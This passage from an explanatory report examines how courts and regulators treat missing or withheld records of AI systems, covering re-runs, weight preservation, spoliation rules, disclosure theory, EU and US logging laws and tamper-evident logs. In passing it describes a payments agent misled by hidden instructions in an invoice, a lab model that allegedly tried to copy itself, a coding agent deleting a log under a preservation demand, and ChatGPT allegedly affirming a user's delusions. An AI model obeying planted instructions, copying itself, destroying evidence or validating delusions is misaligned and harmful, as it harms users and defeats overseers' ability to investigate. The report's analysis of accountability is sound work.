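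The AECL engineers had a worse version of the same problem, because they tested at a speed where the fault never appeared. More runs help only if they reproduce the conditions that trigger the fault. An agent might swap digits only after reading 200 other invoices in the same session, and then 300,000 short sessions would also show no swapped digits.

#### How a guessed prompt can build the answer in

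Without the log, someone who already knows the outcome has to guess part of the prompt. The crudest mistake would be to write an invoice that contains the wrong account number. The agent would pay that account nearly every time, but this would show only that it follows invoices.

Trying many versions and reporting only the most favorable one is harder to spot. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 1% whatever the wording, and the firm's expert tries 20 versions of the prompt with 100 runs each. There is about an 81% chance that at least one version will show an error rate of 3% or more. If the court hears only about that version, it will think the agent makes errors at least three times as often as it does. The operator's expert could do the opposite and report only a version with no errors.

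The two sides could prevent this by agreeing on the prompt before anyone runs it, or by each writing several versions and disclosing every result. They should also test the method on old sessions whose logs survive. If a prompt they reconstruct without looking at the log produces the same payments as the original, their guess about the missing session deserves more trust.

Auditors can test a proposed cause by changing one thing at a time, an approach that AI Investigations calls counterfactual runs. If the firm's inbox holds an invoice with hidden instructions, and deleting those instructions reduces the errors from 12 in 400 to none, then the instructions were causing the errors in the re-run. This doesn't establish that the agent opened the invoice in the original incident, for which the email server's records would be better evidence.

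### Retired models

Re-running the system is impossible if its weights are gone. Developers regularly withdraw old models because keeping each one available costs money, and a lawsuit can easily last longer than a model stays on sale.

Anthropic made the clearest promise to preserve weights in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). It promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and from then on of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were safety, research, users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It did not mention lawsuits or offer outsiders access. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz repeats the objection that the promise could end with the company, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over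 the weights.

A laboratory can store a model's weights without keeping the model available for use. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and, on request, through its API. Anthropic has not promised to do this for other models, and its promise about weights does not cover the operator's instructions, the tools or the software that ran the model. In the laboratory case, the version that allegedly tried to copy itself might have been a test version that was never released and was little used internally. Even a laboratory that had made the same promise could have deleted such a version.

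### What the withdrawal of GPT-4o means for lawsuits

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, when 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. The announcement included no commitment to keep the weights. Between those two dates, a judge in San Francisco granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against the company over deaths and other harm that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. The plaintiffs had argued in their petition, published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), that the first eight cases involved the same product "and even version". *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, which is on the plaintiffs' side, identifies the allegedly defective product as GPT-4o. By 1 December, the number of coordinated cases had reached 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against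 OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The February order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over, but did not address preserving the model. It barred motions about the exchange of evidence in the meantime, although the lawyers still had to discuss outstanding requests. If the pause lasted until the model left ChatGPT on 13 February, the plaintiffs could not have used such a motion to get access to it before then.

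OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* stated that the models withdrawn from ChatGPT would remain available through the API, where an expert could run tests on them. The API is an imperfect substitute because the petition blames features of ChatGPT, such as its persistent memory of personal details, that a bare model in the API does not have. One API model, chatgpt-4o-latest, was meant to follow the version in ChatGPT, but Context Studios' *Farewell, GPT-4o* gave it a separate end date of 17 February. An expert who tests another version of GPT-4o has to show that it behaves like the one the user talked to.

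Where the user's conversations survive in these cases, they already record what ChatGPT wrote. Re-runs could instead show how often the model gives a dangerous reply at a particular point in a conversation and whether a safeguard would have prevented it, which bears on a claim of defective design. An expert could take the conversation up to one disputed message and generate 400 new replies with the original settings and 400 with the safeguard.

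Re-running the system can test a single reply but not months of conversation. If the model had answered differently in the first week, the user would have written something else in the second, and nobody can find out what. A simulated user could supply those messages, but the result would then depend on someone's assumptions about how the real user, who may have died, would have replied.

The fullest test would use the weights from the relevant weeks with ChatGPT's own instructions, memory and safety filters. Only OpenAI could have kept all of those, so the families can run the test only if the company still has them and gives access, either voluntarily or under a court order.

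## What can be inferred from a missing or withheld record

If OpenAI refused that access or said it had deleted the weights, the families' lawyers would ask the court to count the refusal or deletion against the company. An English court dealt with a similar problem in 1722, after a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel.

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a boy took a jewel to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The goldsmith's apprentice pretended to weigh it and took out the stones. The goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence, but he refused and asked for the jewel back. He got only the empty setting, and sued. Nobody could value stones that were not in court, so the judge told the jury to award the price of the best jewels unless the goldsmith produced the stones and showed that they were not "of the finest water", meaning of the highest quality.

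Lawyers link *Armory* to a Latin maxim that a court should presume everything against a person who destroys evidence. Spoliation is the legal term for destroying or altering evidence, or failing to keep it despite a duty to do so. An adverse inference is the conclusion that the missing evidence would have hurt the case of whoever is responsible for its absence.

The judge's instruction to presume that the stones were of the finest water was probably not the best estimate of what the boy had found, because few stones are that good. It was partly a penalty, which the goldsmith could avoid by producing the stones. The instruction concerned only their value, because other evidence showed that the jewel existed and that the shop had taken the stones. A court that presumed from a missing log that the payments agent had sent the $400,000 would be presuming the main fact in dispute.

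### When a lost record counts against a company

American federal courts have a much narrower rule for electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure took its present form in December 2015, and EDRM's *Rule 37* reprints it with the notes of the committee that wrote it. A judge works through it in order:

1. The party had a duty to preserve the record, because it was already in a lawsuit or could reasonably foresee one.
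2. It lost the record because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. Nobody can restore the record or replace it from another source.
4. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm.
5. Only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the record may the judge or jury presume that it was unfavourable. The judge may also dismiss the case or enter judgment against that party.

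In the payments case, the first step depends on when the operator was warned. If the firm complains only after the operator has erased the log on its 30-day schedule, the operator had no duty to keep the log unless it had an earlier warning, such as a fraud alert from the bank. If the firm complains on day 10, the operator has 20 days to stop the deletion. The committee counts routine deletion in good faith in a company's favour, but notes that the prospect of a lawsuit may require the company to suspend it.

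Reasonable steps need not be perfect. A flood or a cyberattack may destroy a record that a company had tried to keep, and judges should expect less from a small business than from a large company with experience of lawsuits. Breaking a separate law on record-keeping does not by itself prove a breach of this duty. The rule applies only to the parties to the lawsuit. If the firm sues the operator alone, the AI developer that supplied the model may let its own copy expire, so the firm should ask the developer to keep it.

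The third step can end the matter. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* recovered Tesla's crash snapshot, so that record was not permanently lost.

Before 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference when a party had lost a record through carelessness. The committee rejected this because a careless company may lose a record that would have helped it. Presuming that every such record would have hurt the company could "tip the balance at trial in ways the lost information never would have". Someone who destroys a record on purpose, by contrast, has probably looked at it or has a good idea of what it contains.

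Intent is hard to prove, especially when the evidence of it is in the company's own messages. A judge who finds only carelessness can still let the jury hear about the lost log. The judge can also exclude a piece of the company's evidence that the log might have contradicted, such as an engineer's recollection of what it contained.

The committee's notes do not cover deletion by an AI agent. Suppose an operator receives a demand to keep a log, and a coding agent then deletes it while clearing disk space. An adverse inference would be hard to justify, because the operator did not mean to deprive anyone of the log and the agent is not a party to the case. A court would do better to ask whether an operator that leaves an agent free to delete evidence has taken reasonable steps to preserve it.

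### Google's disappearing chats

The lawsuits against Google over its Play Store show how a judge can find intent without knowing what the deleted records contained. Google deleted one-on-one chats between employees after 24 hours unless someone turned on a "history" setting, which was off by default according to a US Department of Justice filing. When Epic Games and others sued, Google told the employees concerned to turn history on for conversations about the case, but Judge James Donato said it "left employees largely on their own" to decide which chats might be relevant (Dechert's *Historic Jury Verdict Finds Google Monopolized Google Play Store* (2023)).

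Donato did not object to the 24-hour limit itself. He wrote in the ruling, quoted by Courthouse News, that Google was free to choose any retention period and that the issue was "how Google responded after the lawsuits were filed". Google could have turned history on for everyone who had received the instructions, but it chose not to. Employees were "unable or unwilling" to follow the instructions, according to PYMNTS.

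In March 2023 Donato found that Google "intended to subvert the discovery process", the stage at which the parties exchange evidence (MLex's *Google sanctioned in US Play Store antitrust litigation* (2023)). He ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' costs of pursuing the issue but would not decide the case against it for that reason. That December he told the jury in Epic's trial that it could, but did not have to, infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google. Epic won, but it had plenty of other evidence, so the instruction may have made no difference.

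A judge in Washington, Amit Mehta, treated the same chats differently. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in online search, but he declined to punish it for the deletions because doing so would not have changed his decision. So a court may draw no adverse inference even against a company that deleted evidence in bad faith, if the surviving evidence is enough to decide the case.

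In February 2026, OpenAI similarly accused xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in court of using self-deleting messages while planning to sue OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026). If that is true, xAI had a duty to preserve the messages before anyone filed suit, because a company planning a lawsuit can foresee one.

### How much a deleted log proves

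Rule 37(e) broadly follows the likelihood ratio, which is 1 for a log that expired on schedule before anyone complained.

Now suppose the firm demands that the operator preserve the log, and the log disappears a week later. The auditors assume that an operator would delete the log 30% of the time if its agent was at fault and 5% of the time if it was not. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6, which makes the disappearance as strong a piece of evidence as the bank's 3:12 a.m. time stamp. The auditors' original odds were 1 to 2, and the disappearance would raise them to 3 to 1, or 75%.

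Those figures cover deliberate deletion only. If another 10% of operators lose the log by accident, whoever was at fault, the auditors have to add that to both sides:

(0.30 + 0.10) ÷ (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 2.7

The same starting odds now rise only to about 1.3 to 1, a probability of 57%. If the operator proves that it lost the log by accident, the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.10 = 1, so the loss does not change the odds. This calculation illustrates the committee's argument about carelessness.

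The ratio is most sensitive to the 5%. An operator might destroy a harmless record of the payment because the same log shows that its staff had been reading customers' private emails. If such reasons raised the 5% to 10%, the ratio for deliberate deletion would fall from 6 to 3.

Deleting a log also shows only what the person who deleted it believed. An operator may wrongly think its agent was at fault and destroy the log that would have cleared it, like the suspects in no-body cases who behaved as if they were guilty. Even if the log was damaging, an adverse inference doesn't establish what was in it. It might have shown that the agent misread a digit, that the payment software garbled the number or that the operator had skipped a promised human check. If the laboratory accused of hiding a model's escape attempt deleted its test log the day after a journalist called, the log might have recorded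 something else embarrassing.

### Why silence can be bad news

Rule 37(e) applies only to lost records. If the operator still has the log but won't hand it over, the firm can ask the judge to order it to do so. If a party disobeys such an order, the judge may treat the disputed facts as proved. Judges can also end a case over withheld evidence. A family suing Tesla over their daughter's death has asked a Florida court to do this, saying Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests (Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

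Outside court, nobody can order disclosure, but companies may sometimes disclose voluntarily. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed this with what economists now call the unravelling argument.

Suppose 100 operators each face a complaint about their agent, and each has a log that the public could grade from 1, very damaging, to 100, completely exonerating. If all of them stay silent, the public assumes that each log is about average, or 50. Every operator with a better log than that gains by publishing it. The silent ones now average about 25, so those with logs between 26 and 50 publish too. This continues until only the operator with the worst log has nothing to gain by publishing, and the public can infer from its silence that its log is the worst.

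The argument requires that everyone knows each operator has a log, that publishing it costs nothing, and that nobody can forge one. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the first assumption. If some operators have no log, an operator with a damaging log can withhold it and be mistaken for one of them.

Let *p* be the chance that the facts are bad for a firm and *q* the chance that it holds a record, whatever the facts are. Firms disclose good records and hide bad ones. A firm with bad facts is therefore always silent, either because it has no record or because it is hiding one. A firm with good facts is silent only if it has no record. Overall, a firm is silent if it has no record, with probability 1 − *q*, or if it has a bad one, with probability *qp*. This gives:

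chance of bad facts, given silence = *p* ÷ (1 − *q* + *qp*)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms have bad facts (*p* = 0.2) and 95% of firms hold records (*q* = 0.95). All 200 stay silent, as do the 40 other firms that have no records to produce. The probability that a silent firm has bad facts is therefore 200 ÷ 240, or about 0.83. If only half of firms hold records (*q* = 0.5), 400 of the other firms are silent, and the probability falls to 200 ÷ 600, or about 0.33.

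But a log may contain customers' personal data or reveal how a product works, so many firms with good records will also refuse to publish it. If half the firms with good records stay silent, that adds 380 firms to the 240 already silent. Only 200 of the 620 silent firms, or 32%, then have bad facts.

| Share of firms that hold a record | Silent firms with bad facts if every good record comes out | Silent firms with bad facts if half the good records stay private |
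|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 95% | 83% | 32% |
| 100% | 100% | 33% |

Most AI services keep logs by default, at least for a few weeks, so their operators are near the bottom of the table. Their silence is weak evidence against them if they have innocent reasons for secrecy, and it would be hardly any stronger if every service kept logs. Removing those reasons makes more difference, because silence without them would be strong evidence. A judge can do this by letting an independent expert read the log under a confidentiality order, with customers' names blacked out. If an operator still refuses, few innocent explanations remain.

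In the model, firms also have a motive to keep no records, because silence is less suspicious when a firm may have nothing to disclose. A firm can lawfully avoid keeping records under a zero-retention contract, unless a statute requires the log. The operator chose its contract before the payment, so that choice is weak evidence of what happened that night.

People don't always assume the worst when someone withholds information, although in theory they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which one player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. Another player had to guess the number, and the first earned more for higher guesses. The guessers did not distrust silence enough, so players with low numbers gained by hiding them. Criminal courts sometimes forbid the inference altogether. An American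 prosecutor may not ask a jury to infer guilt from a defendant's refusal to testify, although a company has no privilege against self-incrimination.

Privacy is the most common innocent reason AI companies give for a missing or withheld record. VentureBeat reported that after a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs for a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, objected that the publishers' demand "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments" the company had made to users. The publishers later asked for a full account of the logs OpenAI had destroyed and for possible sanctions, according to Ars Technica. Lightcap's objection may be sincere and still serve OpenAI's interests in the lawsuit. A company with harmless logs would probably have made it too, so it is weak evidence of what the logs contain.

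### The Soelberg chats

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI that December. The lawsuit, as reported by Fortune (2025), alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, affirming his beliefs that a printer in his home was a surveillance device and that his mother had tried to poison him through his car's vents.

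Soelberg had posted some of the conversations online. None of the public ones specifically discusses killing his mother or himself, and according to the lawsuit, OpenAI declined to give the estate the rest. The family accused the company of hiding the rest to protect itself. OpenAI publicly called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the court filings. It would not answer the accusation or explain why it had not shared the logs, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, summarising an Ars Technica report.

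The silence looks worse when compared with another case. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had defended itself against the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, by relying on a "full reading of his chat history" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). If a company publishes chat histories only when they help it, its silence is evidence that the withheld history would not help it, as in the middle column of the table.

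Two cases don't establish such a pattern, though, and their circumstances differed. Raine's parents had already found many of his chats on his phone and quoted them in their lawsuit, so OpenAI was adding context to a record that both sides had. In the Soelberg case, the estate was the victim's but the account was her son's, and his chats may have contained private information about him and others. A cautious company might refuse to release such chats without a court order, regardless of their content.

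OpenAI probably had the chats, since ChatGPT normally keeps them until the user deletes them, but its refusal to release them is not enough to conclude that they were worse than the public ones. A refusal after a judge had ordered disclosure and protected the private material would be much stronger evidence that they were. The case is in a California state court, where Rule 37(e) does not apply. A standard jury instruction there lets jurors infer that evidence was unfavourable to a party if that party intentionally concealed or destroyed it.

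The full history would show whether ChatGPT had discussed violence and whether it had ever urged Soelberg to get help, but the jury would still have to decide whether he would have killed his mother without ChatGPT.

### Evidence that only METR saw

A company can show a record to an outsider who publishes only the conclusions, instead of publishing the record or hiding it. Anthropic did this with evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own research. A laboratory that held every copy of a disputed log could do the same, although Anthropic's evidence did not concern an AI incident.

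*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training and interviews with researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

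Readers can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

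The evidence left after redaction does not fully support METR's conclusion. METR's main analysis found that benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other assumptions gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

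The unravelling argument is little help here, because it depends on everyone knowing which facts a company would want to hide. Rapid progress may worry regulators, but it may also please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's stated reason also fits fast progress better than slow, since a competitor could learn more from methods that work.

METR had one chance to compare a public statement with the private record behind it. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public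 wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In this single comparison, the private record was less reassuring than the public one, as the disclosure models predict.

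On 4 December, Anthropic refused to give a UK House of Commons committee the unredacted report. Writing for the company, White (2026) accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would not help a competitor unless it leaked, so commercial secrecy would explain a second refusal less well than the first.

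### Europe's presumption of defect

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) puts a company that withholds evidence at a disadvantage. Under Article 9, once a person seeking compensation has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential, which removes one of the main innocent reasons for refusing.

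If the defendant still doesn't disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. Unlike an adverse inference under Rule 37(e), the presumption doesn't depend on intent. The difference is reasonable because the defendant still has the evidence and can avoid the presumption by producing it, just as the goldsmith could have produced the stones.

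Suppose the fatal overdose from the AI-controlled infusion pump had happened in Spain, and the developer refused to let the family's experts see its records of known dosing errors. Under Article 10, the court would presume a defect. The family would still have to show that the defect caused the death, but the court would presume this too once a defect was established, if the harm was of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

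The presumption probably wouldn't apply to a log that had expired before the family complained, because the developer would no longer have it at its disposal. A developer could therefore still protect itself by keeping few records. The family would have two other routes. First, the court must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use, a rule similar to the American malfunction doctrine. Second, if the case is excessively difficult to prove, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, the family needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. According to the directive's introduction, people harmed by an AI system need not explain its inner workings to use this second route.

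These rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no equivalent presumption for withheld evidence. A substantial software update can make a product count as new, so an AI model released in 2025 might come under the new rules after such an update.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states must pass by the same date. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot rely on Article 10 directly against a company. The country's courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but could not create a presumption that existing law ruled out.

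The firm that lost $400,000 couldn't use the directive anywhere in Europe. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. A business has to rely on national contract or negligence law.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims, including claims by businesses. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed a breach of duty if they refused, though a payments agent might not have counted as high-risk. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The firm's best protection would be a contract with the operator that entitles it to a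 copy of every log.

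## Laws that require the record to be kept

A contract protects only a firm that negotiated one, but a law can require every company to keep its logs before anything goes wrong. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on AI incidents. However, most of the European rules on logs don't apply yet, and neither state's law requires companies to keep activity logs.

### Europe's logging rules

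The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Others are used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and some kinds of face recognition. The provider is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

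*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

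Providers of other high-risk systems have much more freedom because the Act doesn't specify exactly what data to record, as aai-institute points out in its guide to record-keeping. Technical standards may eventually specify this, but most are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it concerns quality management.

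Article 19, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Six months would have been long enough for the firm that noticed its loss after 45 days and for the Philadelphia police, who learned about Claude's false tip after 81 days.

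*Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, on ai-act-law.eu, lets authorities obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. These articles give no such right to the person the system harmed, who would have to ask a court for the logs, for example under the Product Liability Directive.

A company can also keep logs but be unable to retrieve them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

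None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because the standards and the national supervisory arrangements were late. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a private hospital bought an AI dosing system in July 2028 and the design never changed significantly, the Act would never require the hospital to keep the system's logs.

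### Reporting a serious incident

*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the investigation takes longer, the provider can send an incomplete report first.

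The provider must then investigate. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence that a hurried repair could destroy. But the provider doesn't have to wait for the authorities' permission, and the article doesn't expressly require it to keep a copy of the original system. A provider might therefore comply even if it replaces the model the day after reporting and leaves investigators with nothing to re-run.

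Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect so far. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define them. The exemption for systems already on the market is another reason to expect little effect.

For medical devices, Article 73 will cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because device makers already report other incidents under separate rules. If the AI-controlled infusion pump killed a patient in Europe, the manufacturer would report the death under those rules.

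The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order a company to keep data and documents that the Office needs to check compliance. The power covers AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. It would not cover the operator of the payments agent, which rents its model from another company. The AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so a victim could not rely on that material to build a lawsuit.

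Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty to document applies once the developer knows of an incident, so it doesn't require the developer to log every conversation in case one turns out to matter.

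### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. As Wei and Heim note, the law also creates a way for the public to report incidents.

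Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and may redact trade secrets, but the law's main retention rule requires them to keep the redacted information for five years. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through a records request.

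New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for outsiders to repeat them, until five years after a model's withdrawal. Hochul signed on condition of amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

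| Rule | What a company must keep or report | For how long | Who may see it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, held by providers and deployers | At least six months | Authorities | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents from providers of high-risk systems | No period in the article | Authorities | Formally applies, probably with little effect yet |
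| AI Act, Article 55 | Information on serious incidents from developers of the most capable models | No period in the article | The AI Office and national authorities | Applies |
| SB 53 | Incident reports from frontier developers, and the redacted parts of large developers' documents | Five years for redacted parts | The state receives the reports | In force |
| RAISE Act | Incident reports from large developers | No period for activity logs | The state receives the reports | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

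### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Aviation rules specify in advance what a flight recorder must store and who may use it. An airliner carries two recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls. American rules require it to store up to 88 kinds of measurement and keep the last 25 hours of flight. The cockpit voice recorder stores what the crew said, and on many American airliners it keeps only the last two hours.

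After an accident, the airline must preserve both recorders for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines. The NTSB may publish relevant parts of a transcript but not the voice recording. The aviation regulator cannot use the voice recording to fine an airline or take away a pilot's licence. Otherwise, pilots might have a reason to resist being recorded.

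A short retention period works only if somebody reliably stops the deletion after an incident. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, but nobody switched off its two-hour voice recorder in time, so it recorded over the emergency. Congress responded that year by requiring 25-hour voice recorders, first on new airliners and later on existing ones.

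Cars have event data recorders. American rules don't require them, but any that manufacturers install must record a fixed list of data, including the car's speed and the driver's use of the brake and accelerator in the five seconds before a crash. The data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent or a court order to obtain it. A recorder is useful only if the crash triggers it, though. The module in Coates's Ford should have recorded the airbags going off, but it recorded nothing.

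International rules for some automated driving systems require another recorder, which logs each time the system switches on or off and each time it signals the driver to take over. An equivalent for the payments agent would record whether each order came from the agent or from a person using its login.

Aircraft designers know that altitude will matter in a crash investigation, but nobody can list in advance every email or web page that might mislead an AI agent. Legislators could still require a core record of what an agent does, including the time, the model version, each command sent to a tool, the tool's reply and the name of anyone who approved the action.

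Aviation's choice of who holds the reports is harder to copy, because the AI Act sends incident reports to the authorities that enforce it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the aims of reporting. Wei and Heim found few reporting systems in other industries that combine learning with punishment, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report. America's voluntary system for reporting aviation safety problems avoids this problem because NASA, which has no power over airlines, collects the reports.

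### How a log can reveal tampering

Even if a law requires a log, the company that keeps it may want to change an entry after an accident. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The software gives each entry a hash, a number calculated from the entry and the hash before it, so changing one entry changes every later hash.

Here is a toy version with three entries. The first seal uses a starting value of 1, and the rule is:

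new seal = last three digits of (7 × previous seal + number in the entry)

Suppose the supplier database returned the right account, 5127, but the agent ordered a payment to 5172. The operator later edits the log entry for that order to hide the mistake.

| Entry | Original number | Original seal | Number after the edit | Seal after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account returned by the database | 5127 | 134 | 5127 | 134 |
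| Account the agent ordered to be paid | 5172 | 110 | 5127 | 065 |
| Bank's receipt number | 2046 | 816 | 2046 | 501 |

The last seal no longer matches. In this simplified example, the operator could restore it to 816 by also changing the receipt number to 2361. Real systems use a cryptographic checksum such as SHA-256 as the seal, which makes this kind of tampering impractical.

The operator could instead recalculate every seal and present the edited log as the original. To prevent this, the software has to regularly send the latest seal to someone the operator doesn't control, such as the bank or the firm. If the firm received 816 that night, a log whose last seal is 501 cannot be the original. But if the software sends seals only on the hour, the operator can rewrite the payment entry between 3:12 and 4:00 a.m. without being caught.

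A hash chain protects only what entered the log. If the logging software was off when the agent sent the payment, the chain can be intact even though the payment is missing from it. The chain would also preserve false entries. If the payment software garbled the account number before the log recorded it, the log would show the wrong number as if the agent had written it.

Two precautions reduce these problems. The operator can route every command through separate software that records it before passing it on, so that the agent can't act without leaving an entry and can't edit its own record. The firm can also compare the log with the bank's records every day. If the bank processed 212 payments and the log shows 211, one payment was made without being logged, and the firm would know within a day instead of 45.

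### The order to keep deleted chats

In the lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a court required the company to keep nearly everything. The publishers accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission and say that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces the text. They suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete their chats. If so, the surviving chats would understate how often people did this.

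On 13 May 2025, New York magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. The order required it to keep deleted chats from ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most business use of its API, but ChatGPT's enterprise customers and those with zero-retention contracts were exempt. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June despite OpenAI's privacy objection.

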